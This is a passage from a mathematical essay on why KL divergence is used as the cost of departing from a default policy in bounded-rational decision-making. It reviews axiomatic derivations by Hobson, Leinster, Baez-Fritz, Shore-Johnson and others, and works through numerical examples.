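This covers all policies and defaults with rational probabilities, because we can always divide the default finely enough that m(x) never exceeds n(x). Continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

Leinster has a shorter proof that doesn't use uniform distributions. Let L(s) be the cost of making certain an event that had default probability s. The chain rule gives L(st) = L(s) + L(t), so L is logarithmic. Leinster then splits every action into two versions, which in decision terms are "accepted" and "rejected", as in rejection sampling, and calculates the cost of the same move in two ways. In the running example, making acceptance certain directly costs 0.973. Choosing the action first and then making its acceptance certain costs 0.650 plus the unknown cost of leaving the default policy, so that cost is 0.323.

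This is Ortega's choice-tax identity with one added premise, that the chain rule is an axiom about the cost of moving from q to p. The remainder of 0.323 is then that cost, whereas the algebra alone did not make KL(p‖q) a cost in its own right.

### What each theorem assumes

The theorems differ mainly in the mild conditions they add to the chain rule. According to Leinster, Hobson assumed that relabelling the options doesn't change the cost, that staying at the default has zero cost, that the cost is continuous in both p and q, and that it satisfies a monotonicity condition. Gottwald and Braun describe this condition as a requirement that, for uniform distributions, the cost rises when the policy narrows to fewer options and falls when the default has fewer options. Leinster drops monotonicity and replaces continuity with a much weaker requirement, that the cost be a measurable function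 of q for each fixed p. (Measurability excludes only functions too irregular for anyone to write down explicitly.) He concludes that the cost is c times KL, where c is any real number, so ruling out negative values of c requires a separate assumption that costs are not negative.

Leinster shows that the theorem fails without the condition that following the default has zero cost, because −Σ p log q meets all his other conditions. In the running example, this cost is 1.030 for following the default. It is also linear in p, so with α = 1 a decision-maker using it would pick the action with the highest U + log q, which is C.

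Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, use the language of category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them. Their objects are finite sets with a probability distribution. An arrow groups the elements of one set into the elements of another and carries a hypothesis about how probability divides within each group. For a decision-maker, the distribution is the new policy and the hypothesis is the default's division of each group. They attach a number between zero and infinity to every arrow and require four things:

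- Numbers add when one grouping follows another.
- If a coin toss decides between two arrows, the number for the whole is the average of the two, weighted by the chances of the coin.
- The number is zero when the hypothesis is correct.
- The number is lower semicontinuous, which means that it can jump down at a limit but never up.

The only such numbers are multiples of relative entropy. In the running example, the arrow that groups B with C, under the hypothesis that they split 0.6 to 0.4, is assigned 0.100. The arrow that merges the two remaining groups, under the hypothesis of equal shares, is assigned 0.223. Their composite is assigned 0.323, the sum of the two. Addition along successive groupings and averaging over coin tosses together serve the same purpose as the chain rule.

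Baez and Fritz chose lower semicontinuity because KL isn't continuous where probabilities vanish. Suppose the default gives A probability e^(−n) and the new policy gives it 1/n. As n grows, the KL divergence approaches 1. In the limit, however, both policies give A probability zero, so the decision-maker has not moved and the cost is zero. Requiring continuity everywhere would therefore exclude KL, so the refinement proof can only use continuity away from such points. Their theorem also allows the constant multiplying KL to be infinite, which describes a decision-maker that cannot leave the default.

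They set out to restate earlier results by Petz, found a flaw in his work and repaired it. Leinster took the central trick of his proof from them, so the two theorems are less independent than their different mathematical languages suggest.

### Deliberation as moving probability

None of this explains why a cost of deliberation should satisfy the chain rule. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, start from the weaker assumption that deliberation reduces uncertainty and uses up resources, and ask which costs are compatible with it.

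Gottwald and Braun take their notion of uncertainty from welfare economics. A Pigou-Dalton transfer moves income from a richer person to a poorer one, by at most half the gap between them, which makes the distribution more equal. The same kind of transfer applied to probabilities makes a decision-maker's choice less certain. The reverse step, which they call an elementary computation, moves probability from a less likely option to a more likely one.

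When the default q is non-uniform, an elementary computation relative to q moves probability from one action to another whose ratio p/q is at least as high. In the running example, two such steps turn the default into the tilt. All the ratios start at 1. Moving 0.321 from A to C changes them to 0.36, 1 and 2.61, and then moving 0.008 from B to C gives the probabilities (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

Policy p is further along than p′, relative to q, if a series of these steps on equally likely tickets, with relabelling allowed, leads from p′ to p. Mathematicians call this order relative majorisation. Gottwald and Braun define a cost as any function that is zero at q, does not depend on labels and rises along the order. Every f-divergence with a strictly convex f qualifies, because an elementary computation pushes two of the ratios p/q apart while the average ratio under q stays at 1, and spreading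 values around a fixed average raises the average of a strictly convex function. Conversely, if every f-divergence is larger for p than for p′, then p is further along than p′.

The order leaves many pairs of policies unranked, and different costs can rank those pairs differently. Gottwald and Braun give the example of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), with a uniform default. KL assigns the first a higher cost than the second, 0.059 against 0.044. The f-divergence with f(t) = t^(−3) − 1, which reacts strongly to options that have become rare, assigns the first a lower cost, 0.68 against 0.93. A huge family of costs is therefore compatible with the requirement that reducing uncertainty be costly. To reach KL, Gottwald and Braun add continuity and the chain rule, which they call additivity under coarse-graining, and then apply Hobson's argument. The economists Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen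 Weibull had already used Hobson's theorem in 2002 to justify KL as the disutility of controlling one's choices.

### Is KL the part of the cost that cannot be avoided?

Gottwald and Braun also give a reason to care about the chain rule. They claim that every f-divergence is superadditive, so a decision costs at least as much in one step as in stages. A decision-maker could therefore reduce such a cost by repeatedly splitting its decision, until only a KL cost remained. KL might then be the minimum processing cost contained in every cost function. The version published in the journal *Entropy* repeats both the claim and this interpretation.

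The claim is false. Its stated conditions are that f is convex, differentiable between 0 and 1, and zero at 1. Chi-squared, with f(t) = t² − 1, meets all of them. Take q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and p = (0.9, 0.1, 0), and group the last two options. In one step the cost is

0.81/0.5 + 0.01/0.25 + 0 − 1 = 0.66.

When the decision is split into two stages, the first stage moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), at a cost of 0.64. The second stage, the choice inside the group, moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), at a cost of 1. The decision-maker reaches the second stage with probability 0.1, so it adds 0.1 to the expected cost. Splitting the decision therefore raises the total to 0.74.

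Leinster's weights explain the direction. For chi-squared, the one-step cost exceeds the two-stage cost by

Σ w (w/v − 1) × (cost of choosing within the group),

where the sum runs over the groups. In the running example the group {B, C} gained probability, and the single step costs more. In the counterexample the group's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and the single step costs less. For Tsallis costs of order below 1 the direction reverses.

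Gottwald and Braun's proof fails when it introduces the default. They first prove superadditivity for costs of the form Σ f(p), which contain no default. To extend the result, they divide the options into pieces that are equally likely under the default, as in the ticket argument, and treat the general case as settled. An f-divergence over these pieces does have the form Σ g(p), but g depends on the number of pieces. The first stage of a split decision has fewer options and unequal default probabilities, so it needs a different function. The condition that f be differentiable between 0 and 1 carries over from the earlier result. That range covers every probability p but not every ratio p/q, which reaches 1.8 in the counterexample.

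KL is not the minimum cost either, even in the case they use to illustrate that claim. They consider a uniform default over N options, where N is a power of 2, and a decision-maker that ends with one option for certain. If narrowing two options to one costs one unit, halving eight options three times costs 3 units, which is also the KL cost of going from eight to one in a single step. The chi-squared cost of that step is 7 units. But under the f-divergence with f(t) = 1/(1 + t) − 1/2, which is strictly convex and smooth for t ≥ 0, the cost of certainty is 1/2 − 1/(N + 1). That is 1/6 for two options and 7/18 for eight, so the single step costs about 2.33 units, less than the 3 units under KL. This cost also stays below 1/2 however large N becomes, while log N grows without limit, so no positive multiple of KL is a lower bound on it for all N.

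Gottwald and Braun wrote only that KL "might be viewed" as a minimum, and they listed as an open question which costs can be written as a multiple of KL plus a non-negative term. Bounded costs like this one cannot be written that way. Their proof that only KL is additive under coarse-graining does not use superadditivity, so it is unaffected.

### Why independent decisions are not enough

Additivity over independent decisions may be easier to defend than the chain rule because it doesn't involve stages. It only requires that the cost of choosing lunch and a chess move together equal the sum of their separate costs. But it cannot single out KL, because all the Rényi divergences satisfy it. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) determines exactly which divergences it allows.

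They consider any divergence D that assigns a number from zero to infinity to a pair of distributions, with zero when the two are equal. Besides additivity they assume two things. The first is the data processing inequality: if someone applies the same function to the outcomes of both distributions, for example by merging B and C into one outcome, the divergence does not rise. The second is that D is finite on bounded pairs, meaning pairs for which the ratio p/q stays between 1/M and M for some number M. Then there are two finite measures m₀ and m₁ on the orders from 1/2 to infinity, both endpoints included, such that for every bounded pair

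D(p, q) = ∫ R_a(p‖q) dm₀(a) + ∫ R_a(q‖p) dm₁(a),

where R_a is the Rényi divergence of order a. Less formally, D is a weighted sum of Rényi divergences, possibly over a continuum of orders, and it can include both directions. The orders start at 1/2 because R_a(p‖q) equals a/(1 − a) times R_(1−a)(q‖p) when a is below 1, so including the reverse direction already takes care of the lower orders.

KL is the case in which m₀ puts all its weight on order 1 and m₁ is zero. If both measures put weight 1 on order 1, D is the sum of KL in the two directions, 0.650 in the running example. Mu and colleagues call this sum twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but that name usually refers to a bounded quantity, which can't be additive unless it is always zero. The theorem covers only bounded pairs, so it doesn't determine the cost of dropping an action altogether.

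The proof treats a pair of distributions as an experiment with two possible states of the world, p giving the results in one state and q in the other. One experiment dominates another in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell if it is at least as useful for every decision that depends on the state. This is a demanding relation, and many pairs of experiments are not comparable. Mu and colleagues show when repetition makes such a pair comparable. Among bounded pairs, and apart from borderline cases, one experiment dominates another once someone repeats both often enough if, and only if, it has the higher Rényi divergences at every order and in both directions. Experiments that this condition does not rank stay incomparable however often someone repeats them. Now let experiment P dominate Q after n repetitions. The data processing inequality makes D at least as large for the n repetitions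 of P as for those of Q, and additivity turns that into

n D(P) ≥ n D(Q).

So D must be a function of an experiment's Rényi divergences alone, and it must rise with them. Because D is additive, this function is additive too, and results from functional analysis then show that it must be the integral.

The chain rule therefore restricts the choice much more than additivity with data processing does, leaving one free constant instead of two free measures. Reversed KL is additive and satisfies data processing but fails the chain rule. It does split into stages, but it weights each second stage by the default policy's probability of reaching it, which gives 0.266 + 0.5 × 0.123 = 0.327 in the running example. The total is an expected cost for the decision-maker who carries out the new policy only if the weights come from that policy.

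### Planning one stage at a time

Such a decision-maker gets something practical from the chain rule: it can plan each stage separately. Gottwald and Braun show that the free energy objective splits in the same way as the cost. If X is the first-stage choice and Y the second,

objective of the whole = Σ p(X) × (objective of the second stage after X) − α KL( p(X)‖q(X) ).

The best value achievable at the second stage serves as the utility at the first. In the running example with α = 1, the group {B, C} has the value 1.523, as before, which is an expected utility of 1.644 minus a cost of 0.121. At the first stage the decision-maker chooses between A, worth 0, and {B, C}, worth 1.523, with equal default probabilities. The tilt gives {B, C} probability 4.587/5.587 = 0.821, and splitting that probability 0.356 to 0.644 between B and C produces the same policy as deciding in one step. Gottwald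 and Braun conclude that a decision-maker choosing between decision problems should compare their free energies, not their expected utilities. The result requires the same temperature at both stages. Gottwald and Braun also allow separate temperatures, which give a different objective.

If the cost is chi-squared and α = 1, the best one-step policy is p(x) = q(x) (1 + (U(x) − Ū)/2), where Ū is the expected utility under the default policy, provided that no probability comes out negative. A planner who works in stages applies this formula first inside the group and then to the choice between groups, using the group's best value.

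| Cost and plan | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, any plan | 0.1790 | 0.2919 | 0.5291 |
| Chi-squared, one step | 0.3250 | 0.3450 | 0.3300 |
| Chi-squared, A or {B, C} first | 0.3175 | 0.3276 | 0.3549 |
| Chi-squared, {A, B} or C first | 0.3426 | 0.3321 | 0.3253 |

The same default, utilities and cost lead to three different policies, depending on how the decision-maker splits the decision into steps. Even the most likely action changes. It is B if the decision-maker chooses in one step, C if it first decides whether to take A, and A if it first decides whether to take C.

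Under chi-squared, the decision-maker also changes its plan partway through. If it plans everything in one step, it intends to take B with probability 0.511 if it reaches {B, C}. When it gets there and optimises again, it prefers 0.480. To keep to its plan, it must multiply its temperature on arrival by 0.675/0.5 = 1.35, the group's probability under the plan divided by its default probability. So the right temperature under chi-squared depends on how far the decision-maker departed from its default to reach the current choice, and it has to remember that. Under KL, it needs only the default, the utilities and the temperature for the choice still ahead.

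## Which consistency rules for the chosen policy lead to KL?

The chain rule is a condition on the cost, but consistency can also be required of the chosen policy. Under chi-squared, the most likely action depended on how the decision-maker split its decision. John Shore and Rodney Johnson's *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1978; journal version 1980) builds a derivation on ruling out this kind of inconsistency. It starts with a rule that takes a default and some new information and returns a new distribution. When the same information can be taken into account in several ways, the rule must give the same answer for all of them. The derivation places no conditions on a cost or on a measure of information.

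Their subject is inference. The default is an estimate of an unknown true distribution, the new information consists of known expected values, and the rule returns a better estimate. For a decision-maker, a required level of expected utility takes the place of the known expected values. Suppose the decision-maker in the running example must reach an expected utility of 1.35. Every policy on the line segment between (0, 0.65, 0.35) and (0.325, 0, 0.675) does so, and the rule must select one. Minimising KL gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the exponential tilt at α = 1. Minimising chi-squared gives (0.127, 0.396, 0.477).

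Shore and Johnson also assume that the rule minimises some functional H(p, q) over the policies that meet the requirement. They do not specify H at the start, and the axioms narrow the choices for H.

### What the four axioms exclude

*Uniqueness* requires the rule to return a single policy. Total variation fails this test. With the running default, utilities of 0, 1 and 1 and a required level of 0.8, the decision-maker must move 0.3 of the probability away from A. The total variation is 0.3 however the decision-maker divides that probability between B and C.

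*Invariance* requires that the chosen policy not depend on the coordinates used to describe the actions. Suppose a driver picks a speed between 50 and 100 km/h by maximising plain entropy, with no default. Describing the options by speed spreads probability evenly over speeds and gives a 1/2 chance of driving faster than 75 km/h, but describing them by the time needed for 100 km spreads probability evenly over times and gives a 1/3 chance. KL avoids this because a change of coordinates multiplies the densities of p and q by the same factor at each point, so their ratio doesn't change.

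*Subset independence* requires that information about a group of actions lead to the same proportions within the group whether the decision-maker applies it to that group alone or to the whole policy. *Updating Probabilities* (Caticha and Giffin, 2006) uses a version called locality, under which information that does not refer to a group leaves the proportions inside it unchanged. Squared distance, Σ (p − q)², violates this rule. Suppose the default probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the only requirement is that A's probability fall to 0.2. Minimizing squared distance adds 0.15 each to B and C, which changes their ratio from 3:2 to 9:7, although nothing in the requirement distinguishes B from C.

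*System independence* applies when the decision-maker has separate information about unrelated systems, such as a required utility for lunch and another for a chess move. Handling the two systems separately must give the same answer as handling them together. Nearly all the controversy is about this axiom.

### How the functional narrows

The argument starts with subset independence, which requires that the way the decision-maker divides probability among a group's actions not depend on what happens outside the group. H's trade-off rates between those actions then can't depend on outside events either. In general, only a sum over actions, Σ g(p(x), q(x)), or an increasing function of such a sum, has this property for every group.

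Invariance then fixes how g depends on its two arguments. Cut an action into two identical halves, each with half the default probability and half the new one. The halves together must contribute what the whole contributed, so g(p/2, q/2) is half of g(p, q). The same holds for a cut into any number of parts, so g grows in proportion to its arguments, and

g(p, q) = q g(p/q, 1) = q f(p/q),

apart from terms that have no influence on where the minimum lies. This is the form of an f-divergence.

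System independence selects the function f. The proof is easiest to follow when the decision-maker pays a price α per unit of cost. With an f-divergence as the cost, and provided no probability falls to zero, the best policy satisfies

α f′( p(x)/q(x) ) = U(x) − μ,

where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take two unrelated decisions, and let r and s be the ratios p/q of one action from each. The utilities of the two decisions add. If the joint policy is the product of the separate policies, the joint ratio is rs, and the condition becomes

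f′(rs) = f′(r) + f′(s) + k

for some constant k. Choose the utilities so that one action in each decision keeps its default probability. For those two actions r = s = 1, which gives k = −f′(1). So f′(t) − f′(1) turns products into sums, and a smooth function that does so is a multiple of log t. Integrating gives f(t) = c t log t plus a multiple of t − 1, and that last part adds up to zero over the actions. What remains is c times KL. Shore and Johnson reach the same functional from a separate requirement on each decision.

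Shore and Johnson's 1980 argument had a gap for finitely many options. With a finite list, the invariance axiom only covers relabelling the options, which is too weak for the argument about cuts. Plain entropy then satisfies all four axioms even though it ignores the default. It would move the decision-maker in the running example from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) even with no requirement to meet. In 1983 Johnson and Shore published a correction that added an axiom requiring the default to stand when there is no new information. This excludes plain entropy and every mixture of log p and log q other than KL. *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) states this axiom for a uniform default, under the name maximality, and notes that the original list lacked it.

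### Duplicated actions

Suppose action C can be carried out in two equivalent ways, C1 and C2, both with utility 2. If its default probability of 0.2 splits into 0.1 and 0.1, the exponential tilt at α = 1 gives each version 0.265, for the same total of 0.529 as before. The chi-squared policy at α = 1 gives C a probability of 0.330 before the split and each version 0.165 after it. The total also stays the same under any other f-divergence, and under any Rényi divergence, because each term in the sum inside its logarithm halves when p and q both halve. Invariance to such splits therefore gives no reason to prefer KL to chi-squared.

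The protection holds only if C's default weight is also split between C1 and C2. If each instead receives the original weight of 0.2, and the decision-maker rescales the default to sum to 1, the probability of C under the tilt rises from 0.529 to 0.692, although the options are the same. Neither KL nor any other divergence can correct a default that gives an action extra weight because it has more than one description.

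### Two unrelated choices

Suppose a decision-maker chooses between an option of utility 0 and an option of utility 1, with a uniform default and α = 1. Under KL, it takes the better option with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731. If it faces two unrelated decisions of this kind and treats them as one decision among four combinations, it takes both better options with probability 0.534, which is 0.731 squared, because the joint policy is the product of the two single-decision policies.

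Under chi-squared, the optimal policy for a single decision picks the better option with probability 0.625. Making two such decisions independently would pick both better options with probability 0.391, but optimizing them jointly gives 0.375.

| | Better option in both | Better in the first only | Better in the second only | Better in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, joint optimum | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
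| Chi-squared, independent choices | 0.391 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.141 |

The better option still has probability 0.625 in each decision considered alone, but the two choices are now correlated, even though nothing in the defaults or the utilities connects them. The probability of taking the better option in the second decision is 0.600 after taking the better option in the first, and 0.667 after taking the worse one.

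The effect remains if, instead of trading utility off against divergence, the rule must give each decision an expected utility of 0.625. Each decision has only two options, so this requirement fixes its probabilities, and the rule can choose only the correlation between the decisions.

| Measure minimised | Probability of the better option in both |
|---|---|
| KL | 0.391 |
| KL with p and q exchanged | 0.403 |
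| Rényi or Tsallis, order 1/2 | 0.397 |
| Rényi or Tsallis, order 2 | 0.375 |

Rényi and Tsallis measures of the same order share a row because each is an increasing function of the other, so the same policy minimizes both. Every Rényi divergence is additive over independent decisions, but additivity does not guarantee system independence. Additivity means that the divergence of a product policy is the sum of the divergences of its parts, while system independence requires the optimal policy to be a product. Reversed KL is also additive and also fails system independence.

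### The policy is fixed but the price is not

Shore and Johnson say that maximising any function other than entropy leads to inconsistency unless that function has the same maxima. Any increasing function of entropy does, so their result does not single out entropy itself. Likewise, KL and its square have the same minima.

When the penalty in the running example is the square of KL, the decision-maker's best policy is (0.141, 0.273, 0.587), the exponential tilt at a temperature of 0.853. An ordinary KL penalty with α = 0.853 gives the same policy, so an observer could not tell from this one decision which penalty applied.

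The difference appears when there is a second decision. Suppose the decision-maker faces two unrelated copies of the example at once, and the cost is the square of the total KL. The joint policy is still a product, but the temperature rises to 1.094 and the probability of C in each copy falls from 0.587 to 0.499. Deliberating more about one decision raises the cost of deliberating about the other. If system independence also applies to decision-makers who incur a cost, then handling the decisions together must give the same policies as handling them apart. This excludes the square of KL and every other increasing function of KL except a constant multiple, because the marginal cost of a nat must not depend on how many nats the decision-maker uses elsewhere. This conclusion is stronger than Shore and Johnson's, and it needs the constant marginal cost as an extra premise.

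### The dispute over system independence

Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviewed these proofs and concluded that they are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that rules that maximise a Rényi entropy also satisfy the part of the axioms he considers reasonable. For a decision-maker with a default, the corresponding rules minimise a Rényi divergence.

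Two meanings of "independent" explain why the example with two choices seems to contradict him, with order 2 giving 0.375 where consistency calls for 0.391. Caticha and Giffin distinguish having no evidence that the systems are connected from knowing that they are independent. In the first case, Shore and Johnson let the rule search all joint distributions and require the result to be a product. In the second, the rule searches only among products.

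The whole Rényi family passes the test under that second restriction. For a product policy, the sum Σ p^a q^(1−a) over the pair is the product of the sums for the two decisions, so minimising it under separate requirements means minimising each factor separately. In the example, the only product that meets both requirements has the value 0.391, so minimising at any order gives that product. Caticha and Giffin prove that the only functionals of the form Σ q f(p/q) that pass are this family and its limiting cases, KL and reversed KL.

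They also claim that one universal functional must apply to all independent systems, and that this forces KL. But the factorisation holds for any two decisions, alike or not, so under this reading a decision-maker who used order 2 for everything would never reach a contradiction. Getting from the family to KL therefore requires a premise beyond consistency for systems known to be independent.

When deviating from the default has a cost, the consistency rule excludes some divergences even if the decision-maker is restricted to product policies, which treat the two decisions as independent. With a chi-squared cost on the pair at α = 1, it takes the better option in each decision with probability 0.618, compared with 0.625 when it faces only one decision. The probability falls because the chi-squared cost of deviating in one decision raises the marginal cost of deviating in the other. Rényi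 divergences add across independent decisions, so they still satisfy the rule.

Physicists debated the same axiom because many of them use the Tsallis entropy for systems whose parts interact strongly. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, argued that such entropies break the multiplication rule for independent events even when no data connect the events. They found that the joint probabilities that would justify the Tsallis entropy for two systems are not products of the separate probabilities. The fall from 0.391 to 0.375 is a bias of this kind.

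Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms*, replies that the axioms do not apply to the strongly correlated systems he has in mind. The number of possible states of a system grows exponentially with its number of parts N if the parts are independent, but may grow only as a power N^ρ if they are strongly correlated. In the second case, a Tsallis entropy of order 1 − 1/ρ is proportional to N, as thermodynamics requires of an entropy. He gives the example of a chain of magnetic spins at a quantum critical point, where no one can measure one block of the chain without affecting the rest. Information about each block separately is then unavailable, so the axiom about such information does not apply. He also denies that the order is merely a number fitted to data, and lists cases in which physicists have derived it from the dynamics.

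In their *Reply to C. Tsallis*, Pressé and colleagues (2015) answered that the axioms do not assume that systems are independent. The axioms only determine what follows when systems are independent and the data about them come separately. Correlations of any strength can enter through the data or the default. For instance, the correlations in a standard model of interacting spins come from a constraint on neighbouring pairs, and without that constraint the same method gives independent spins. Pressé and colleagues add that the growth of entropy with size has to be derived for a particular system and can't determine which functional to maximise.

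Their answer is the better one for a decision-maker. If two decisions are connected, the connection belongs in the joint utility (a heavy lunch makes a good chess move less likely) or in the joint default. Chi-squared adds the same kind of correlation to every pair of decisions, connected or not, and the sign and size of that correlation depend on the order of the measure, not on how the decisions are related.

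Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in Statistical Inference*, locate the disagreement precisely. For a uniform default, they state Uffink's theorem as follows: a rule satisfies the Shore-Johnson axioms, maximality included, if and only if it maximises

( Σ p^a )^(1/(1−a))

for some order a above zero, or an increasing function of this. To single out Shannon's entropy, the case a = 1, one needs an extra premise, which they call strong system independence. It allows anyone to treat disjoint subsystems as having independent distributions. Shore and Johnson used this premise in their proof when they wrote the joint result as a product. Jizba and Korbel object that data containing no information about a connection do not show that there is no connection.

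They support the objection with two physical cases. In one, a single measured average constrains a pair of quantum particles. Over part of the range of that average, maximizing Shannon's entropy gives an entangled state, although an unentangled state fits the measurement equally well. In the other, the sideways momentum of particles from proton collisions at very high energy fits curves of order 1.05 to 1.10 better than the curve of order 1. Both cases concern correlations that exist in nature whether or not the data record them, so they bear on estimation, but they don't show that a decision-maker should correlate its unrelated choices.

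Allowing the correlations also brings back the inconsistency that the axiom was meant to prevent. At order 1/2, in the running example with a required utility of 1.35, solving the decision alone gives C a probability of 0.549. Solving it jointly with an identical, unrelated decision that has the same requirement, with correlation allowed, gives C a probability of 0.554. Considering the second decision therefore changes the probabilities for the first, apart from any correlation between them. The wider class satisfies the axiom when the decision-maker searches only among product distributions, but in general fails it otherwise.

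Oikonomou and Bagci, in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018), hold that Rényi entropy violates both subset and system independence. The table above agrees on system independence, but their claim about subset independence is harder to accept, because under a fixed requirement Rényi entropy selects the same distributions as the sum Σ p^a, which has the additive form that the axiom requires. In *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson*, Jizba and Korbel restate the older axioms on entropy itself in a generalised arithmetic and again arrive at Uffink's class. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds an axiom that a uniform distribution must reveal nothing about the order. Within that class, only Rényi entropy satisfies this axiom, which does not fix its order.

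### Do rules for beliefs bind policies?

Caticha and Giffin base their axioms on the view that past learning is important, so one should revise only those beliefs for which new evidence has arrived. This is a strong reason when the default is an estimate, because the estimate summarises earlier evidence and changing it without new evidence would discard some of that information. But a default policy may be only a habit or the first thing that comes to mind, and a decision-maker loses nothing by changing the relative probabilities of habitual actions. The argument applies better when the default represents trusted behaviour, as it does for developers who want to change a language model only in the respects that the reward covers. Subset independence then requires the rest of the model's behaviour to keep its old relative probabilities.

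Caticha and Giffin derive Bayes' rule as a special case of minimising KL, which also ties KL to rational belief. This is little help in choosing between measures, however. When we learn that an event has occurred, minimising any f-divergence with a strictly convex f gives the default probabilities conditional on that event, just as Bayes' rule does.

Beliefs and policies differ most on system independence. Estimating that two unrelated systems are correlated is a claim about the world, and it is unfounded without evidence, but choosing a correlated policy is not a claim about the world. In the example with a required utility of 0.625 for each decision, the correlated and independent policies both yield 1.25 in total, because the expected utilities add and depend only on each decision's separate probabilities. If chi-squared is the decision-maker's true cost, correlation lowers the cost for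 the pair slightly, from 0.129 to 0.125. Calling the correlation a bias assumes that the decision-maker should not have such a cost, which is the point in question.

To collect the saving of 0.004, the decision-maker must take the better option in the second decision with probability 0.600 or 0.667, depending on what it did in the first. Someone who picks lunch at noon and a chess move in the evening would have to remember lunch while playing chess, and two people who decide for the same firm in different cities would have to talk to each other. In practice, the saving is unlikely to justify that effort. But decision-makers who handle unrelated choices separately will produce product policies whatever their cost function. System independence then describes how they are organised, and an observer can't infer from it which divergence their cost function uses.

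## Does KL measure something a decision-maker spends?

None of the axioms so far refers to energy, time or any other resource that deliberation uses. If KL also measured the use of a real resource, that would support it independently of the axioms. Exact formulas exist for the use of several resources, but they don't all lead to KL.

### Energy

In their 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun represent a state of knowledge by a gas in a box at a fixed temperature. A particle that could be anywhere in the box stands for a uniform distribution, and pushing in a wall narrows the distribution. The push takes work because the gas presses back. With N particles at temperature T, the pressure at volume V is NkT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V₁ to V₂ gives

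work = NkT log(V₁/V₂).

For one particle, halving the volume takes 0.693 kT of work and shrinking it to a tenth takes 2.303 kT. So kT corresponds to α, the penalty per nat.

This example supports using a logarithm, but not KL in particular. Compression raises the density by the same factor everywhere in the smaller box. When p/q is constant wherever p is positive, every Rényi divergence equals the logarithm of that constant. KL differs from the other Rényi divergences only when deliberation favours some actions over others without excluding the rest.

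Suppose each action is a state of a small physical system, which visits the states with probabilities q. If we lower the energy of each state x by U(x), the system settles into the exponential tilt with α = kT. The most work anyone can extract on average during the change is the expected utility under the tilt minus α KL(p‖q). In the running example at α = 1, this maximum is 1.027, which is the value of the decision.

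Only an infinitely slow change reaches the maximum. *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun, 2017) applies the physics of faster changes to decisions. It counts energy as work when the energy levels move and as heat when the system moves between states. If the levels drop all at once, the system is still following q, so the average work is the default's expected utility, 0.700. It falls short of the maximum by 0.327, which is the reversed divergence KL(q‖p). The energy released afterwards, as the system moves towards the tilt, is lost as heat. Splitting the drop into two equal steps, with time to settle after each, raises the average work to 0.864, and ten steps raise it to 0.995. In general, the shortfall is α times the KL divergence between the probabilities of the system's path and those of the same path run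 backwards, so it is never negative.

The thermodynamic work is therefore a lower bound, and real computers use far more energy. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the 0.323 nats in the example correspond to about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ordinary processor uses thousands of times kT to switch one logic gate, and it must switch many gates to compare three utilities. Its energy use depends on the hardware and the number of operations, not on KL. The gas model also leaves out the search for a good action, because whoever pushes the wall must already know which side of the box to empty.

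### Message length

An ideal code for the default gives action x a message of length −log q(x), so common actions have short messages. If the decision-maker in the example switches to the tilt but keeps this code, its messages average 1.327 nats. A code designed for the tilt would average 1.004 nats. The difference, 0.323 nats, is the KL divergence of the tilt from the default.

That difference measures how much longer the decision-maker's messages are than they would be under a better code, not how much they grew after the switch. They averaged 1.030 nats before the switch, so they grew by only 0.297. If the decision-maker chose A every time, KL would be 0.693, yet its messages would shrink from 1.030 to 0.693 nats. KL is the right penalty only if someone holds the decision-maker responsible for not updating its code.

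A closer match is a decision-maker with two parts, one that deliberates and one that acts. The acting part knows only the default, so the deliberating part must send it a message to make it act according to p. Information theorists call this problem channel simulation. In it, the two parts share a list of random draws from q, prepared in advance, so the message only has to give the position of one draw.

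The deliberating part must choose the position so that the resulting action has exactly the probabilities p. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017), by Li and El Gamal, uses a method that gives each draw a time. The times increase along the list by random gaps that average one unit. The deliberating part divides each draw's time by the ratio p/q for its action and picks the draw with the smallest result. In the running example, the ratios are 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645. If the list starts with A at time 0.4 and C at time 1.1, the results are 1.12 and 0.42, so the deliberating part picks C unless a later draw has a smaller result. Draws of action x arrive at rate q(x). Dividing their times by p(x)/q(x) changes the rate to p(x), so the earliest arrival is x with probability p(x).

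Suppose the decision-maker faces varying situations and its default is its average policy across them. Let I be the average KL divergence of its policies from this default, in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, proves that the information in the message, given the shared list, need be no more than

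I + log₂(I + 2) + 1 bits.

It is never less than I, and using a message made of whole bits adds at most one bit. The 2017 upper bound was I + log₂(I + 1) + 4. Any upper bound that depends only on I needs the logarithmic term, because some problems come within a constant of the 2017 bound.

For a single decision, the average number of bits needed can be far from KL. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. At α = 1 the tilt takes the good option with probability 0.731, which gives a KL of 0.160 bits. The two parts can do this by using a shared random number to decide whether to send a message, which happens with probability 0.462. The message is one bit that names the good option. When there is no message, the acting part follows a shared coin toss. The good option is then chosen with probability 0.462 + 0.538/2 = 0.731, and the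 average message is 0.462 bits, almost three times KL.

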